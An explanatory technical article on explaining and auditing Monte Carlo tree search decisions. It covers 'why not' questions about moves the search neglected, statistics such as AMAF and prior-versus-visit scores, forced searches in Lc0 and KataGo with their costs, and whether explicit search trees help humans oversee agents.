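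The user chooses a question template and fills in the blanks. The explainer translates the question into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures, such as "on every branch, the passenger arrives within the allowed time". It then checks the statement against the states in the search tree and puts the result into English. In one sample answer, the search simulated about 150 futures, and the vehicle missed the requested time in about 10% of them.

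If the user asks why the passenger did not get another vehicle, the explainer checks that vehicle's branch for broken rules, such as too many passengers, and then for delays. This works badly when the branch has few or no visits. The published procedure records a problem only when it finds a state that breaks a rule, so an unvisited action would pass every check. If three simulated futures contain no late arrival, the true rate of late arrivals could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence, treating the futures as independent).

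An and colleagues acknowledge that the tree contains little information about neglected alternatives, and they provide a separate question for them: "Can you tell me more about assigning the passenger to the green vehicle?" The program then resumes the search from the neglected branch and answers from the enlarged tree. But the user has to know to ask this, because the program answers the ordinary "why not" question using only the existing tree.

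In one study, 82 participants rated these explanations higher than a map or a picture of the search tree. An and colleagues also report that participants found answers from the extended search the most informative about the planner's accuracy. Participants rated those answers 4.08 out of 5 overall, against 3.98 for ordinary "why not" answers, but averaging the ratings for the five scenarios reverses the order, with 4.00 against 4.05. The study therefore shows no clear preference between the two. It measured participants' opinions of the explanations, not whether the explanations were correct.

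Later systems accept free-form questions. An, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to sort questions about a decision into 26 types and write the matching logic, as described in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*. Some questions need data from a single position in the tree, while others need averages over many positions or a comparison of two branches. They tested the system on 620 questions with handwritten reference answers. With one attempt per question, a GPT model with the logic passed an automatic test of factual consistency 72% of the time, compared with 42% for a GPT model alone.

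The logic evidently helps the language model read the tree correctly. But an answer can match the tree in every detail and still be based on a single visit, and the description of the system includes no step for gathering more evidence about a neglected action.

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add such a step. They also drop the logic, because experts have to rewrite it for every new problem. Their system works as follows:

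1. The program saves the search tree, including visit counts and value estimates.
2. A language model identifies the type of question and the position and action it concerns.
3. An answerability check decides whether the tree contains enough evidence.
4. If it does not, the program runs more simulations from the relevant position.
5. The language model writes an answer from the resulting statistics.

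Lu and colleagues tested the system on 21 handwritten questions about FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player slides on ice and must avoid holes. The answerability check was right about all 21, but it relies on handwritten rules and a person's involvement. The language model identified the action correctly in only 15, and a mistake could send the extra simulations to the wrong branch. The researchers did not evaluate the extra simulations separately, so the experiment does not show whether the system gives good answers about neglected actions.

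Lu and colleagues also checked whether each explanation mentioned the key evidence, and 15 of the 21 passed every check. Mentioning the evidence doesn't guarantee a coherent argument, however. In the example they print, the program moved left, and the explanation first gives a high risk of 34.1% as the program's reason for rejecting a move down. Later it puts the risk at 58.4% for moving left and 78.4% for moving down. It also leaves out one of the four directions, and they point out that the user can't tell whether that move was unavailable, underexplored or ignored.

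FrozenLake has four actions per position, and the transport problem has one per vehicle. A search without priors can easily try each action many times, so "why not" questions are much easier to answer in these problems than in Go, where KataGo's sample search did not visit 354 of the 358 legal moves.

### Extra statistics from the search

A search can also collect information about a move without visiting it at the root. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) builds explanations from statistics that some searches already keep to play better. The program runs in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and uses no game-specific knowledge beyond the rules.

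One such statistic, MAST, is the average result of all simulated games that contain a given move, regardless of the position. NST does the same for short sequences of moves, so it can show whether a move usually works as a reply to the one before it. RAVE and its variant GRAVE use only simulations that pass through the current position, but count a move as if it had been played first even when it came later. Kowalski and colleagues call the resulting average an AMAF score, for "all moves as first".

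All-moves-as-first (AMAF) statistics could help answer a "why not" question about a barely visited move. In an example from Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row, the move K14 has five visits and 1,090 AMAF visits. Its estimated chance of winning is 20% based on the ordinary visits and about 51% based on the AMAF visits. The AMAF estimate uses far more data, but that data comes from simulated games in which K14 was usually played later, after the position had changed. A sacrifice that works only on this turn could therefore have a very low AMAF score. Programs like AlphaZero and Lc0 also have less AMAF data, because they evaluate positions with a network instead of playing simulated games to the end.

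The same Gomoku example shows how an explanation can mislead if it ignores visit counts. The program labels 89 of the 221 legal moves a "highly likely win" and 84 a "highly likely loss", yet it gives its chosen move only a 54.91% chance of winning. If the 89 labels were right, the position would almost certainly be won. The likely reason for the mismatch is that most of these moves had only one visit, and a single simulated game gives a win rate of either 0% or 100% unless it is drawn. The split of 89 to 84 is also close to what coin flips would produce.

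According to the explanation, the program passed over M14, which had an estimated 100% chance of winning, because its AMAF score was slightly worse. Kowalski and colleagues don't report M14's visit count, but if it was one or two, the user needs to know that most. They present the program as a proof of concept and did not test it with users.

### Comparing the prior with the final visits

In a prior-guided search, the record contains the network's guess before the search and the distribution of visits after it. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, compare the two to look for positions where the right move seems wrong at first. They train a model to generate such puzzles, and two of the measures they consider come from AlphaZero:

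score policy = final share of visits − prior, for the move with the most visits

score prior drop = final share of visits − prior, for the move with the highest prior

Suppose the search gives 80% of its visits to a move with a prior of 3%, and only 5% to the network's top-ranked move, which had a prior of 60%. The first measure is +0.77 and the second is −0.55. Someone with thousands of full search records could use these numbers to find the games in which the search favoured a different move from the one the network ranked first.

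These measures cannot show where the search should have overturned the network's prior. The first covers only the most-visited move, so it leaves out unvisited moves. If an auditor computes the same difference for every move, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.1% gets −0.001, however good or bad it is. A difference that small looks like agreement between the network and the search, even though the search never examined the move.

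These comparisons were of little use even for finding surprising puzzles. Feng and colleagues measured how well each statistic ranked 21 counter-intuitive positions above 20 others. Score policy had an average precision of 0.34, while a random order would get a little over 0.5. (Their table labels score policy a Stockfish statistic, although its definition uses AlphaZero's probabilities.) The search depth at which Stockfish first found the solution did best, at 0.74, and their final formula uses only this depth and the material that the solution captures. The numbers are imprecise because they come from only 41 positions, and a statistic that measures surprise poorly could still be good for finding disagreements between a network and its search.

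The Stockfish depth has the same limitation, because it is defined only if Stockfish eventually finds the solution. But Stockfish does not use AlphaZero's priors. If it finds a winning move that AlphaZero never visited, an auditor learns that AlphaZero missed something, which comparing AlphaZero's own prior and visits could not reveal.

### Running new queries on the engine

An auditor who has the engine and the network can run several kinds of new query, the quickest of which is to list every move with its prior. Lc0's VerboseMoveStats option does this and also prints the value network's own estimate and the exploration bonus for each move. Lc0's default policy temperature of 1.36 changes the priors, so the auditor needs to set it to 1 to see the network's original probabilities. For KataGo, *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, a third-party programming library, returns similar fields, including a second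 prior that estimates how likely a human is to play the move.

Lc0's MultiPV setting changes only how many principal variations it displays, so requesting 35 lines doesn't make it spend more simulations on the lesser moves. In a conventional engine such as Stockfish, the same setting makes the program search each requested line properly.

A user who ran into this difference asks how to get comparable lines from Lc0 in *How to get the "usual" Multi PV with MCTS engines?*, a discussion on a chess programming forum. Others suggest playing each move on the board and searching from there, or writing a short program that does this for all moves, one after another or in parallel. Another option is "searchmoves", a command in the standard protocol between chess engines and their interfaces, which restricts the search to certain root moves. KataGo's list of permitted moves has the same effect.

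The auditor can also widen the search at the root by raising the exploration constant there. The sample configuration file in Lc0's documentation sets a separate root constant of 2.95, while the default for the whole tree is 1.75. By the first-visit condition, with 800 simulations and Lc0's default first-play value, the higher constant lowers the prior a move needs for a first visit from about 0.64% to about 0.39%. The constant would have to be nearly 12 to reach moves with a prior of 0.1%.

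Raising the policy temperature also widens the search, but at every position in the tree. If the network considers one move 6,000 times as likely as another, the default temperature reduces the ratio to about 600 and a temperature of 2 reduces it to about 77. This makes the search shallower, and one forum reply warns that similar changes to the selection rule would ruin the search. Restricting the root to one move avoids the problem because the search below that move runs normally.

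Lc0's smart pruning may abandon moves that the auditor wanted to include. Setting its factor to 0 turns it off.

Finally, the auditor can play each legal move, including those the search left out, and run the value network once on the resulting position. AutoGo, a Go program with a teaching mode, displays something similar for its top moves. Users can compare the value network's estimate after each move with the value after search and see whether the search raised or lowered it.

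### The cost of checking every move

Suppose a chess position has 35 legal moves and the original search used 800 simulations. Giving each move its own search of that size takes 35 × 800 = 28,000 simulations. If every move also has 35 replies, a separate search for each two-move sequence takes 35 × 35 × 800 = 980,000. The table continues this calculation and gives the time at 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero's speed in match play.

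| Half-moves forced | Sequences | Simulations at 800 per sequence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 28,000 | 0.35 seconds |
| 2 | 1,225 | 980,000 | 12 seconds |
| 3 | 42,875 | 34.3 million | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 1.2 billion | 4.2 hours |

Scoring each final position once with the value network takes only one evaluation per sequence, so all four-move sequences would take about 19 seconds. Go requires more computation because an empty board has 362 possible moves. Running 800 simulations for each takes 289,600 in total, and doing the same for every two-move sequence takes about 105 million.

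Checking all first moves in one chess position is therefore practical for a match-strength machine, even though it takes 35 times as much computation as the original search. Doing this throughout a game in which the program makes 60 moves would take about 1.7 million simulations, or 21 seconds. Checking every two-move sequence would take about 12 minutes per game.

The second move matters because the opponent's best reply determines what a move is worth. An auditor checking only the move the program played can force each of the 35 replies to it, which again takes 28,000 simulations. This would help find an error like AlphaGo's possible neglect of Lee Sedol's wedge, if the value network's estimates reflect the strength of the reply soon enough.

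Enumeration cannot go much deeper. The queen sacrifice that Sadler's copy of Leela missed was the eighth half-move of its line, counting from Leela's mistake. Forcing every sequence of that length would take more than 700 years at AlphaZero's speed.

Auditors could save time by scoring all moves with the value network and searching only those with the best estimates, but this would exclude moves that look bad until a later follow-up, which are among the moves a prior-guided search is most likely to neglect. The highest of many estimates is also likely to be too high. If all 35 moves are equally good and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest will exceed the true value by about 10 points on average. The value output's 97.0% success on forgotten puzzles came from comparing only two moves.

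Separate searches have the same problem to a lesser degree, because averaging removes some of the random error. For a fair comparison, the auditor should also search the played move in the same way as the others and with the same budget, since its original average may come from 700 visits that the program allocated under different conditions.

### What a forced search can miss

Forcing a move removes the effect of only that move's prior. After that, the search uses the same network and selection rule. The threshold of about 0.55% for 800 simulations and a gap of 0.2 now applies to the opponent's replies, and a higher threshold applies to the follow-ups.

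A move might have a prior of 0.1% and be good only because of a follow-up with a prior of 0.5%. The original search never visits the move. The forced search visits it 800 times but never tries the follow-up, and returns a poor average. An auditor who trusts this result would conclude that the program had lost nothing by skipping the move. To guarantee that the search tries the follow-up, the auditor would have to force the move, the opponent's reply and the follow-up, which takes 34.3 million simulations if the auditor doesn't know which moves to look for.

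A larger budget for each move reduces the problem, but the budget needed can be very large. Even when given the first move of Plaskett's puzzle, Leela needed 5.5 million positions to find the mate. An audit with 800 simulations per move would almost certainly have missed it, and one with 5.5 million per move would have taken over 190 million in total.

The forced search also uses the same value network, so it can repeat the network's errors. If the network wrongly evaluates a certain type of fortress as winning, every forced move that leads to one will get a high value. An engine with a different network, or a conventional engine with its own evaluation, provides more independent evidence. Engines that agree may still share a mistake, but a solved endgame or a forced mate is conclusive.

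Even a completely reliable result answers a different question from the one the user asked. Suppose a program chose a move with an average value of 0.55 and gave another move, X, a prior of 0.1% and no visits. The auditor forces X and gets one of two results:

- X comes out at 0.65. The program probably missed a better move.
- X comes out at 0.40. The program was probably right not to play X, but it did not reject X because of this value, which it had never computed.

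In both cases, the program passed over X because its exploration bonus stayed too small during the 800 simulations. This fully explains how the selection rule excluded the move, and the auditor can verify it from the prior and the search settings. It will disappoint a user who hoped for a reason based on the position. A chess reason such as "X loses a piece" comes from the auditor's new search, so an explanation should present it as a later finding, alongside the original visit count.

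If a system adds simulations to the saved tree before answering a "why not" question, it cannot distinguish the visits that influenced its choice from the later ones unless it kept the original counts. Its answer could then describe a comparison it made only after the decision.

To test more directly whether the low prior made the difference, the auditor can repeat the original search with the same total budget and raise only X's prior, for example to 5%. If the program now chooses X, the low prior was decisive. If X gets 30 visits and is still not chosen, that increase would not have been enough at that budget. Lc0's parameter list has no setting for the prior of a single move, so this test would require a modified version of the program.

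### Whether an explicit tree makes an agent easier to oversee

One argument for tree search is that people can inspect the alternatives a program considered. Lu and colleagues describe tree-based approaches as "naturally interpretable" and prefer explanations that come from the system's actual decision process to summaries constructed afterwards. They add that this advantage does not carry over well to Monte Carlo tree search. Its trees are lopsided, its values come from large numbers of simulations, and its selection rule favours both moves that look good and moves it has not yet tried. Users who see only the chosen action and some statistics don't know why the program rejected the other actions.

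A search tree does provide evidence about a choice that a system without search lacks. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with agents that choose actions directly, without a search tree. To answer "why not" questions, it builds a separate causal model and trains decision trees to imitate the agent, so its explanations can be wrong if the imitation is inaccurate. Visit counts avoid this source of error because the search itself used them to choose its move.

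The same paper found that when people explained an agent's behaviour in their own words, they mostly mentioned a future action that the current one makes possible. A principal variation provides this kind of explanation for a well-visited move, but the search has no continuation to report for a move it never visited.

In programs like AlphaZero, the case for oversight also depends on how much of the decision is made in the tree. In KataGo's sample search, the network's priors had already excluded almost all the legal moves. Someone inspecting the tree can therefore check how the program compared a handful of moves, but most of the narrowing happened inside the network.

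An explicit tree still gives the overseer a definite list of the moves the search left out, as long as the program saves the zero visit counts and the priors with them. The overseer can use that list to choose which moves to force. But the list covers only positions that the search expanded, so a missed reply eight half-moves down may not be on it.
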